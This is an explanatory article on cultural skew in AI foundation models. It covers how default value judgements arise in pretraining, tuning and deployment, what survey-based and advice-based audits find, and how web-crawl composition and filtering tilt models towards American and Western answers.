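# Cultural skew in foundation models: where default value judgements come from, why audits leave some in place, and what comparing models reveals

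## What does it mean for a model to have default values?

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains on broad data and adapts to many uses. The most familiar ones are language models, which generate the text in chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use these assistants to fix code and translate letters, but also to ask how to raise a child, how to handle a quarrel with a friend or whether to change jobs. Answers to such personal questions depend partly on values, which differ between and within societies.

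A default judgement is the value-laden answer a model gives when the user has not stated a culture, values or point of view. Researchers use the term cultural skew when these answers, or the data behind them, lean systematically towards some regions, languages or cultures.

### Questions that facts leave open

Some questions have answers that anyone can check, such as the length of a flight or the rate of income tax in Singapore. Others look open only because the user left out necessary information. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) gives the example "Is this contract enforceable?", which nobody can answer without knowing the jurisdiction. Once the user names one, local law mostly determines the answer.

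A third kind of question remains open even when all the facts are known. Suppose a user writes that they have a good job offer from a company abroad and aging parents who live nearby, and asks whether to go. The user doesn't name a country or indicate how they rank family against work.

One reply recommends taking the job because such an offer may not come again, the higher salary could pay for a carer, and the user can agree on regular visits before leaving. Another recommends staying and looking for work closer to home because health can fail quickly in old age, a person overseas cannot help much in an emergency, and the burden would fall on any siblings who remain. Both replies are well written, and every sentence could pass a fact-check, but they weigh personal ambition and family duty differently.

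Suppose moving would gain the user an amount *c* in career terms and reduce what they can do for their parents by an amount *f*. A reply that recommends moving because the gain outweighs the loss must give career a weight *w*<sub>c</sub> and family a weight *w*<sub>f</sub> such that *w*<sub>c</sub> × *c* is greater than *w*<sub>f</sub> × *f*. If *c* = 6 and *f* = 4, each unit of career must count for more than two-thirds as much as each unit of family. Facts about salaries, flights and the parents' health help to estimate *c* and *f*, but they don't determine the weights, and even putting career and care on comparable scales takes some judgement. Many people would reject the calculation because they believe no salary can outweigh a duty to one's parents, but that belief also ranks family against career, and does so more strictly.

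Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought", and usually trace it to David Hume. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) combines it with value pluralism, the view that several values can be legitimate and still conflict, with no single correct order among them. On the paper's account, some values are still more coherent than others or fit a situation better, so a pluralist can object to a reply that recommends going abroad for a trivial pay rise while the user's parent is in medical danger.

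Making a model more intelligent would not solve the problem either. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make."

When we say that a model has default values, we are describing its answers. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question. It identifies values from patterns in the responses and makes no claim about the model's inner nature. Answers can also vary from one run to the next, so a default is a tendency. If 80 of 100 fresh conversations about the job abroad end in a recommendation to go, that is the model's default on this question, even though the other 20 end differently.

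### Three stages at which a default can arise

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into six steps, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. To study values, we only need to distinguish between pretraining, alignment tuning and use.

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its processing units, to make the correct continuation more probable. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant. Given the opening of an advice column about a job abroad, a base model tends to continue it the way similar columns in its training data do. If most of those columns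 urge the reader to take the job, most of the model's continuations will too.

Alignment tuning, which many developers call post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training process rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they do not. Both methods train the model towards somebody's idea of a good answer. If enough raters like advice that encourages independence, their ratings will push the reply about the job in that direction.

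Developers also publish model specifications, which describe how a model should behave and which instructions take precedence. OpenAI's separates hard rules, which no user or client company can override, from defaults, which it describes as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. In Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally favour good judgement over strict rules, and explain that by "good values" they do not mean a fixed set of correct ones. OpenAI wrote its document mainly for human readers, whereas Anthropic wrote its own mainly for the model. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as intended, and Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) adds that no document can anticipate every value that might come up in millions of conversations. Much of the everyday advice models give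 therefore depends on whatever their training happened to produce.

When a model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed while its input text changes. Part of that text is the system prompt, instructions that a developer or deploying company places before the user's message. A relocation agency might use it to tell the model to be encouraging about moves overseas. The user's message may contain a clue about their background, such as the name of a town or a remark that they are an only child. Many products also use retrieval augmentation, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. A government guide to elder care and a recruiter's brochure would give the same model different material for its advice. Strictly speaking, a default belongs to a model in a particular setting, so two products built on the same model can have different defaults.

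Identifying a model's defaults requires testing. An audit is a structured examination of a model, or of its use, against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for assessments by outsiders with deep access to a company's non-public information, but much of the research on culture works without that level of access and analyses the answers to carefully chosen prompts. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), for instance, deliberately leaves the country out of its prompts and records which country's legal and administrative system the model supplies.

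That kind of audit detects an assumed setting. A reply about the job abroad may also assume a setting, for example by taking for granted that there are good care homes near the parents. The user can correct that assumption with a fact, but to correct the weight the reply gives to family duty, they have to say what they care about.

### What researchers measure when they measure culture

To judge whether a model's answers fit a culture, researchers need a reference population, a group of people whose answers they can compare with the model's. Cultural alignment means how closely the two sets of answers match, and also efforts to improve that match. The result depends heavily on how researchers define the group, and they often define it loosely. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and found none that explicitly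 defined culture. Their choice of data defined it implicitly, with 37 of 90 using a geographical region as a proxy, 35 using a language and 17 using both. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) reports that researchers who do draw a boundary around a social group most often use national borders.

The reasons are practical, since international surveys sort respondents by country and every prompt is in some language. But a country holds many cultures, and each person belongs to several, defined by religion, region, class, profession and other things. Which of them matters depends on the situation. For the user with the job offer, being an only child from a devout family may matter more than nationality.

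People who share a main language can also differ widely in their values. The World Values Survey, which uses a common questionnaire around the world, includes a question on whether it is a child's duty to take care of an ill parent. Mandarin is the main language in both China and Taiwan, but 62% of the Chinese sample agreed strongly in 2018, according to the IHSN's *World Values Survey* catalogue entry (2023), compared with 21.3% of the Taiwanese sample in 2019, according to the IHSN's entry for that survey (2024). With milder agreement included, the figures are about 98% and 75%. These percentages come from raw counts that are not weighted to match the population, so they may be somewhat off, but weighting is unlikely to close the forty-point gap in strong agreement.

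Even good survey figures give limited information about the running example. Nearly everyone in the Chinese sample agreed that the duty exists, but we can't infer from this how many of them would turn down a job for it. In Taiwan, about one respondent in eight disagreed with the statement outright, so opinions there vary and no single reply can represent "Taiwan's values" on this question. Anthropologists would call such percentages a thin description because they record what people in a group say, but not the reasons those people would give for it.

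### Knowing about a culture and answering from it

*CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) sorts over 375 papers by the ability each tries to measure or improve. It lists knowing a culture, behaving in line with its values, and predicting survey answers as separate abilities. A model might report the Chinese figures on parental duty correctly and still advise every user who names no country to take the job. It might also recommend staying without knowing any of those figures.

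Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange, but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. To measure the effect more widely, they compared the share of right answers to English questions that began with a line such as "I live in Turkey" with the share for the same questions in the local language with no country named. The first was usually more than 10 percentage points higher, and for one small model in Bengali the gap reached 68. Weaker Bengali could account for some of that. But the gap shrank sharply when the researchers put a local word, such as the name of a dish or a city, in front of the question, which suggests that the models had the knowledge but the plain question did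 not bring it out.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conduct rather than facts, using 9,261 everyday situations built from descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the norm in Indonesia is to set it aside and open it later. Three openly available models either chose between two courses of action or gave advice in their own words.

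| Model | Chose the documented behaviour, country named | Free advice fitted the norm, country named | Free advice fitted the norm, no country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6% | 58.2% | 43.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 63.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 87.3% | 74.5% | 51.9% |

The first column makes the models look better than the other columns do, because guessing would score 50% on the two-way choice. The two columns of free-form advice are comparable, and in those, just naming a country raised scores by 14 to 23 points. The models are small by current standards, and rules about presents are a less serious matter than leaving one's parents. Still, the experiment separates what a model can draw on from what it produces unprompted.

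When the prompt named no country, the three models behaved much as they did when it named the United States. Survey comparisons of values also tend to show this pattern, but it has exceptions. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors that models produced when no culture was named with those they produced for the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil. The default metaphors for time and death tended to be closer to the American ones, but in some comparisons those for success and freedom were closer to another country's.

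### One adviser for many countries

Human advisers have leanings too, but people in Jakarta, Lagos and Oslo ask different relatives, priests and career counsellors, whose leanings differ. If people in all three cities ask the same model about the job, they can all get advice with the same leaning. People whose circumstances happen to fit the default get suitable advice without explaining their situation, while the rest have to know to mention where they live and what obligations they have to their families.

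Users often don't tell a model what they value. Huang and colleagues took 700,000 conversations with Claude from a week in February 2025 and kept the 44% in which the replies called for interpretation more than fact. Users stated no values in 54.9% of these conversations, while Claude expressed none in only 1.4%. The comparison is uneven because the method counted implied values for Claude but only explicit ones for users. Claude's most common values were also everyday ones such as helpfulness and professionalism. Still, the results suggest that in about half of such conversations, the user doesn't say outright which considerations should come first.

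A model's default values can also vary with the language of the conversation. Anthropic later compared about 310,000 conversations in 20 languages, adjusting for task, topic and the values that users expressed. Claude's replies leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. A Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who show Claude the same business plan could therefore form different opinions of its merits, and neither could easily notice this from their own conversation alone. Anthropic does not yet know which properties of the training data cause the variation, or how much of it users would want.

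## Whose values do models' default answers resemble?

Most research on this question treats a model as one more respondent to an international survey. The World Values Survey has run in waves since the early 1980s, and the European Values Study asks many of the same questions, so researchers often merge the two into a data set called the Integrated Values Surveys. Hundreds of thousands of people have answered these questions, so a researcher can ask a model the same ones and see which countries' answers are closest to the model's.

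### From a questionnaire to a distance

Many of these studies use the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed. It places countries by their residents' answers to ten questions. The questions ask how happy people are, whether they trust others, whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, whether they have signed a petition, how much God matters in their lives and how proud they are of their nationality. They also ask whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified, which national goals should come first and which qualities children should learn.

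One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end give more weight to religion, authority and traditional family norms. The other axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, gender equality, participation and quality of life. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) also describes this second axis as measuring how far people plan their lives independently of family obligations. This is close to what the user with a job offer abroad has to decide, although none of the ten questions is about caring for parents.

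Researchers reduce the ten answers to two coordinates using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of answers that capture the most variation between respondents. A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores. The two axes retain only 39% of that variation, so countries that are close together on the map can still differ considerably in their answers.

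Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, applied this to AI. They told each model to respond as "an average human being", without naming a country, and asked the ten questions. They repeated this with nine similar wordings, ran the answers through the survey's own formula and averaged the results. The gap between a model at (*x*<sub>m</sub>, *y*<sub>m</sub>) and a country at (*x*<sub>c</sub>, *y*<sub>c</sub>) is then the ordinary straight-line distance:

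*d* = √((*x*<sub>m</sub> − *x*<sub>c</sub>)² + (*y*<sub>m</sub> − *y*<sub>c</sub>)²)

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the procedure and placed GPT-4o at 3.66 on the self-expression axis and 0.18 on the secular axis. An invented country at 0.66 and −0.82 would differ from GPT-4o by 3.00 and 1.00, a distance of √(9 + 1), or about 3.16. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 1.28 and 0.39, differs from the same country by 0.62 and 1.21, a distance of about 1.36. Claude is closer, but the distances don't show that GPT-4o differs from the country mostly on self-expression and Claude mostly on secularism.

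### What the early comparisons found

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) used 262 variables from the World Values Survey, far more than the ten map questions. They compared the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations with those of an OpenAI GPT model, which they asked each question 1,000 times. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away.

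They then measured how closely the model's answers tracked the average answers in each nation, and compared this with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 nations with data on both, the correlation was −0.70, so the match weakened considerably with distance. The researchers described the model's answers as WEIRD, an acronym psychologists use for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

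The pattern also appeared in a task that did not mention values. A person given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" can pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, or with shampoo because people use them together. The model's choices over 20 such sets most resembled those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, reports that results changed little in the team's follow-up tests with newer models and Spanish questions.

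The 2024 journal version of Tao and colleagues' study covers 107 countries and territories and five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. All five models leaned towards self-expression values. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana.

The researchers then changed the instruction to describe an average human being born and living in a particular country. This cut the mean distance between GPT-4o's answers and national averages from 2.42 to 1.57. The match improved for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. The effect on GPT-4o varied widely by country, with the distance falling from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rising from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan and from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, whose averages it had matched almost exactly before the change.

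A distance can also be small just because a country's values are close to average. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, all now old, to answer a different values questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers clustered near the middle whichever country the prompt named, so India, whose real scores are close to the world average, had the smallest error. To correct for this, the researchers divided each country's distance from the world average by the models' error for that country. On this ratio, where higher is better, the United States scored 1.99, Germany 1.13 and Bangladesh 0.59.

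### Newer models on the map

Later models also lean towards self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve, including some from Chinese and European developers. Ten answered enough questions to be given a position, and all ten were on the self-expression side. Their exact coordinates are less reliable, since changing the prompt's tone moved one model by 2.4 units. Most of the twelve were also small models that people can run on their own computers.

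Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested more capable systems: Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6-Plus. They asked each one to estimate how a population would divide among the possible answers, which tests how the model represents people in general more than any view of its own. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the 40 countries' latest survey positions. Naming the country reduced the error to between 0.15 and 0.24. These distances are on a different scale from the earlier ones, so the errors may look smaller than they would on the older map.

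The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the study's map, so an estimate placed at the centre would have missed by about 0.40 on average. When the prompt named no country, all four models missed by more than that, so their answers for an unspecified population were some way from the middle of the world's range.

Even when a country was named, three of the four models placed populations too far towards self-expression. Gemini was the exception. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries with the largest errors, and Iran had the smallest. The models' answers were also out of date. For each country whose position on the map had changed, the researchers found the survey wave that best matched a model's answer. For Gemini, that wave was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one, and for Claude it was 7 years older.

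Naming a country helps with Jordan but hurts with Finland, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer tests. Country prompts worked best for places whose survey answers differ from English-speaking norms in several ways at once, such as India, China and Kenya. Britain, Canada and the United States were among the hardest cases, where the prompts changed the answers but often didn't bring them closer to the survey. Models seem to reproduce broad differences between countries more easily than small ones.

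### When people ask for advice

Few people ask a chatbot to rate how justifiable abortion is from 1 to 10. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) instead gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas that each ended with "What should I do?" In one, which is close to the running example, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad while their aging parents need support. Others concern an arranged marriage, a husband who wants his wife to stop working, and a manager who has made a bad decision.

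The audit covered ten countries. For nine of them, each model received every dilemma in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with the sentence "I am from [country]", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, each model received one English version that named no country. This produced 840 responses. The paper reports seven languages, but its list of countries includes nine languages. Two other AI models rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the ratings and subtracted an anchor, a figure from the World Values Survey converted to the same scale. A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the anchor.

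The mean gap was +0.76. GPT-5.4 and Claude were nearly equal at +0.92 and +0.89, and Gemini was lower at +0.46. The following breakdown averages the paper's published scores and anchors, so some gaps differ from the paper's by a few hundredths because of rounding.

| Country | Advice score | Survey anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.20 |
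| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.71 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.53 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The paper names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but its figures show larger gaps for Russia, China and Brazil than for India. India received the least individualist advice of all the countries, with a score close to the balanced value of 3.

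Japan is the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the anchor. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded. In support of this, adding "I am from Japan" to a Japanese prompt lowered the average score from 3.90 to 3.63. Naming the country evidently made the models' advice more group-oriented.

Whether they overshot depends on the anchors, which are the weakest part of the audit. The paper takes its anchor for divorce from survey question Q45 and its anchor for authority from Q71. But in the survey's questionnaire for that wave, Q45 is about whether greater respect for authority would be good, and Q71 is about confidence in the government. The conversion also puts Japan at 5.00 on two of the five items. A national average could reach the end of a scale only if every respondent gave the same extreme answer. Because a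 model cannot score above 5, the gap for Japan could never be positive on the four dilemmas that use those items.

The advice scores don't depend on the anchors and are better evidence of a lean. They average above 3 for every country. One of the AI judges also rated the advice at about 4.6 out of 5 for favouring personal autonomy and 2.77 for favouring family. These scores are one model's ratings of another's writing, and the judges were given the user's country, which may have affected their ratings. The two judges' scores correlated only moderately (0.575).

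### What country averages conceal

Suppose half the people in a country rate abortion as 1 on the ten-point scale and the other half rate it as 10, so the national average is 5.5. A model that answers 5 closely matches that average, even though everyone's own answer is at least four points away.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, avoided this problem by comparing models with individuals, using 50,116 respondents to the 2023–24 European Social Survey from 29 European countries and Israel. The Ghent University team asked ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek the survey's questions on values and opinions. They asked each question 20 times in English and kept each model's most common answer to it.

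For every question, the team divided the difference between a person's answer and the model's by the number of possible answers, and subtracted the result from 1. If a respondent chooses 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the model chooses 7, the score is 1 − 4/11, or about 0.64. A person's alignment score is the average over all the questions that every model answered. The models' overall averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest averages, and both often chose the midpoint, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

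Swedes had the highest average score and Bulgarians the lowest. The gap was 0.09, or roughly one step on an eleven-point question. The differences between countries barely shrank when the team reweighted the samples to give every country a similar mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics. Sweden's lead therefore isn't simply due to having more graduates or fewer churchgoers.

Yet country alone explained only between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in individual scores. A set of 15 personal characteristics explained about as much or somewhat less. Country and characteristics together explained at most 42.8%, for Claude Opus 4.7, so for every model more than half the variation was between people with the same country and characteristics.

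Within the European sample, people who were better educated, more comfortable financially or less religious tended to agree more with the models. Protestants scored about half a step closer to the models than Muslims, who had the lowest average agreement of any social group in the study. Some of this reflects the choice of questions, since several concerned gay rights and gender equality. On these, most models either declined to answer or supported equal rights. People on farms or in the countryside also scored above average, as did those who spent little or no time online, which fits the usual picture less well.

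How much country matters also depends on what counts as a value. The team repeated the analysis with 21 questions that describe a person with some general trait or aim and ask how similar the respondent is. Country explained much less of the variation in these answers for most models. Two people who both value fairness in the abstract may disagree about income redistribution or adoption by same-sex couples, and national politics probably influences answers to these practical questions more.

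Telling a model more about a person doesn't necessarily solve the problem of averages. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested this by giving two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, the demographic backgrounds of real respondents to the European Social Survey. Within a country, the models' answers barely correlated with what the individuals had said. Larger models may do better, but a user who mentions being a 40-year-old engineer from Sofia can't assume that the reply will reflect much more than a general idea of Bulgarians.

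### What a resemblance can tell us

The country closest to a model's answers may still be far from them. In the principal component analysis by Atari and colleagues, the GPT model fell closest to Western countries on the first two components, which explained about a third of the variation, but it was an outlier from the human populations on the third and fourth. Two of the small Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested gave answers so secular that they fell above the top of the published map. Calling such a model "Western" describes which way its answers lean, but exaggerates how much it has in common with people in Western countries.

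A match on survey questions also doesn't guarantee similar advice. Tao and colleagues point out that people's answers to values surveys correlate with how they behave, but that we can't assume the same of a model. A model might give moderate ratings on a questionnaire and still tell most users to take the job abroad. Despite its faulty anchors, the advice audit is useful because it examined the kind of text that people act on.

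A model whose default answers are closer to a population's is not necessarily better. In a country where most people consider homosexuality unjustifiable, a model could reduce its distance by adopting that view, and a gay user there would get worse advice as a result. A survey can measure how far the default is from the majority's answers, but not whether it should be closer.

Finally, we can't tell why a model's answers resemble a country's values from the resemblance alone. GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's, but OpenAI is an American company and very little of the internet is in Finnish. Tao and colleagues suggest that the lean towards self-expression could come from the English prompts, the mix of texts in the training data or the values of developers based in the United States. All three would push a model towards the same part of the map, so we can't tell from its position which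 of them is responsible.

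## How does skew in the training data reach the answers?

A model can acquire a skew from its training text before developers tune it as an assistant. Commercial developers rarely publish that text, so researchers study public collections instead, many of which start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. According to the survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), most developers train on some web crawl that overlaps with Common Crawl.

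### What the web archive contains

*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6% of pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 archive, compared with 1.3% for Turkish, 0.7% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic. English may be much less dominant on the web itself. *www state of multilingualism*, by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online, puts it at about 20% of all web pages, barely ahead of Chinese at 19%. The two counts use different methods, and some of OBDILCI's figures are estimates, but a gap that large suggests that the archive over-represents English. Common Crawl acknowledges the problem and in December 2024 launched a project to address it with help from speakers of other languages.

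Among languages other than English, the amount of text often has little to do with the number of speakers. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a dataset that the AI company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl's non-English pages. It contains 134 million documents in Dutch and 58 million in Standard Arabic, according to *Apertus* (2025). Dutch has about 25 million speakers, while Standard Arabic is the main written language of several hundred million people.

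Common Crawl also groups its pages by the ending of their web addresses, which gives a rough idea of region.

| Address ending | Share of pages, 2009 | Share of pages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com and .net | 80.4% | 45.0% |
| European | 4.8% | 29.7% |
| Asian | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| South American | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| North American | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| African | 0.03% | 0.6% |

North America's share looks tiny because most American sites use .com. The archive has become more varied since 2009, but it still holds about fifty times as many pages from Europe as from Africa.

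Most pages' web addresses don't reveal a region. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb, and succeeded for 25.6%. In a sample they could check, only 41% of the labels they trusted most matched the country the page declared. Nobody can therefore say precisely how much of this text comes from Nigeria or Peru.

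The English part of the data is itself skewed towards American usage. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched six pretraining datasets for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. The average share of American spellings ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. For vocabulary, the range was 61% to 75%. Spelling is an imperfect guide to a writer's culture, but schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia mostly follow British conventions, so the count probably gives some indication of those countries' share of the data too.

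### What filters and deduplication change

Developers discard most of a web crawl before training. When *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reproduced the filters behind RefinedWeb, a widely used public dataset, 13% of the text remained.

Such filters are meant to remove spam, menus and gibberish, but a rule that works for English can fail elsewhere. One common rule drops pages on which too many lines lack closing punctuation, but Thai doesn't normally use full stops. Another drops pages whose average word is too long, which is a problem for Finnish because it forms very long words. In the tests for *FineWeb2*, some methods of setting the filters' limits caused a single filter to remove over 75% of the text in at least one language, or to remove nothing. Hugging Face therefore adapted its limits to each language.

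Many developers then rank the remaining pages with a classifier, a small model that learns from examples what good text looks like. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites a 2022 finding by Gururangan and colleagues that classifiers that take their examples from Wikipedia and similar sources tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Style can also affect the ranking separately from content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style can raise its "educational" score.

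Selecting training text for general knowledge can also narrow what models know. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) graded documents by how closely their content depends on a particular place or culture, with local government notices at one end of the scale and mathematics at the other. Models trained on only the most universal text had narrower knowledge of law, social science and regional history.

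The evidence is mixed. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extended an English classifier to other languages, trained models on the top 10% of documents and found no added regional or cultural bias. However, it compared them with models trained on data selected by another quality filter, so it could not detect a preference that both filters shared.

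Developers usually judge a data filter by the test scores of models trained on its output, so they can miss losses that the tests don't measure. *FineVision* (2025) cites an experiment on captioned images in which keeping only the English captions weakened a model's cultural understanding but raised its scores on Western-centred tests.

Deduplication, which removes repeated copies of a text, also changes the mix. An agency report carried by 500 news sites can count 500 times or once. FineWeb2, the non-English dataset, contains about 4.6 billion of the 30.9 billion documents in the two Hugging Face datasets, so English makes up roughly 85% of the total. That is about twice its share of the crawl, partly because Hugging Face removed duplicates from the English text only within each periodic crawl, but from the other languages across all crawls. An English page that stayed online for years can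 therefore appear many times, while a Dutch one appears once. Developers can rebalance languages during training, but they have to decide on a balance.

### How a mixture of cultures becomes one answer

If 70 of 100 training passages about a job abroad advise the reader to go, a base model will tend to give that advice a probability of about 70%. When the question doesn't indicate the writer's culture, those passages come from several cultures, and the model's probability becomes a weighted average:

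*p*(*a* | *q*) = Σ<sub>c</sub> *p*(*c* | *q*) × *p*(*a* | *q*, *c*)

Here *a* is an answer, *q* the question and *c* a culture. The weight *p*(*c* | *q*) is the probability that text like this question comes from culture *c*, and *p*(*a* | *q*, *c*) is the support for the answer within that culture. By Bayes' rule, the weight is proportional to *p*(*c*) × *p*(*q* | *c*), the culture's share of the corpus multiplied by how often its writers produce such questions. A country with many career advice columns will therefore have more weight on the job question than its share of the corpus.

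Suppose the training text comes from three cultures, X, Y and Z. Answer A is to take the job, and answer B is to stay near one's parents.

| Culture | Weight | Support for A | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 90% | 72.0% |
| Y | 0.15 | 30% | 4.5% |
| Z | 0.05 | 20% | 1.0% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 77.5% |

A model that samples answers in proportion to these probabilities will recommend the job to about three users in four, including users from Y and Z, where most people would advise against it.

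Many products also make a model favour its more likely outputs. A temperature setting of 0.5, for example, squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which raises A from 77.5% to about 92%. Always picking the most likely answer raises A to 100%, so the advice to stay never appears, even though the model assigns it a probability of 22.5%.

If each culture had equal weight, support for A would be (90 + 30 + 20) / 3, or about 47%, so a model that always picked the most likely answer would give B every time. The opinions within each culture are the same as before, and only the amount of text from each has changed.

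A partial correction to the data can easily go unnoticed. If a developer halved X's weight to 0.40 and kept the ratio of Y to Z the same, support for A would fall to 52.5%. Sampled answers would change considerably, but the most likely answer would still be A until X's weight fell below 0.36.

The formula is a simplification, since a model doesn't contain a weighted list of cultures, and a real reply can discuss both options. But experiments have confirmed that training text influences the opinions a model expresses. In *From Pretraining Data to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues further trained two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved in the direction of the added text, although most of the shifts were small. Those models predate today's assistants,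 and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

### Which country a model assumes

We can get an indication of the weights *p*(*c* | *q*), which can't be read directly from a model, by asking it factual questions whose answers differ by country. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a benchmark built from 44 such questions, including ones about the emergency phone number and the legal drinking age. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and supplied answers for 49 places. The researchers then asked 32 models the questions without naming a country.

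In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer was also a correct local answer 26% of the time, but the models' responses included it 50% of the time. The excess averaged 24 points and ranged from almost nothing for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

American facts completely replaced local ones in only 6.5% of responses. For example, one model, when asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the American one. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one unnecessarily. In another 8.7%, it gave an answer that suited the United States and some of the countries where people speak the language, such as 911 as the emergency number in Spanish, which works in Mexico but not in Spain.

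Within a language, places with more speakers were better represented in the models' answers. Answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina appeared more often than their share of the Spanish answer key would suggest, and answers for Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua appeared less often. On a scale where 1 means proportionate representation, a tenfold increase in population went with a rise of only 0.19. This pattern is broadly consistent with the training mixture, since larger populations tend to write more. But population explained only 41% of the variation between places, and instruction-tuned models gave American answers more often than their base versions did, so pretraining text can't account for all of the skew.

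LocQA also tests which setting a model assumes, not how it weighs a career against family.

### Speaking a language and answering from its culture

More training in Dutch makes a model better at writing either answer to the job question in Dutch. It doesn't necessarily give Dutch opinions more weight, because the model can learn an opinion from English text and express it in Dutch.

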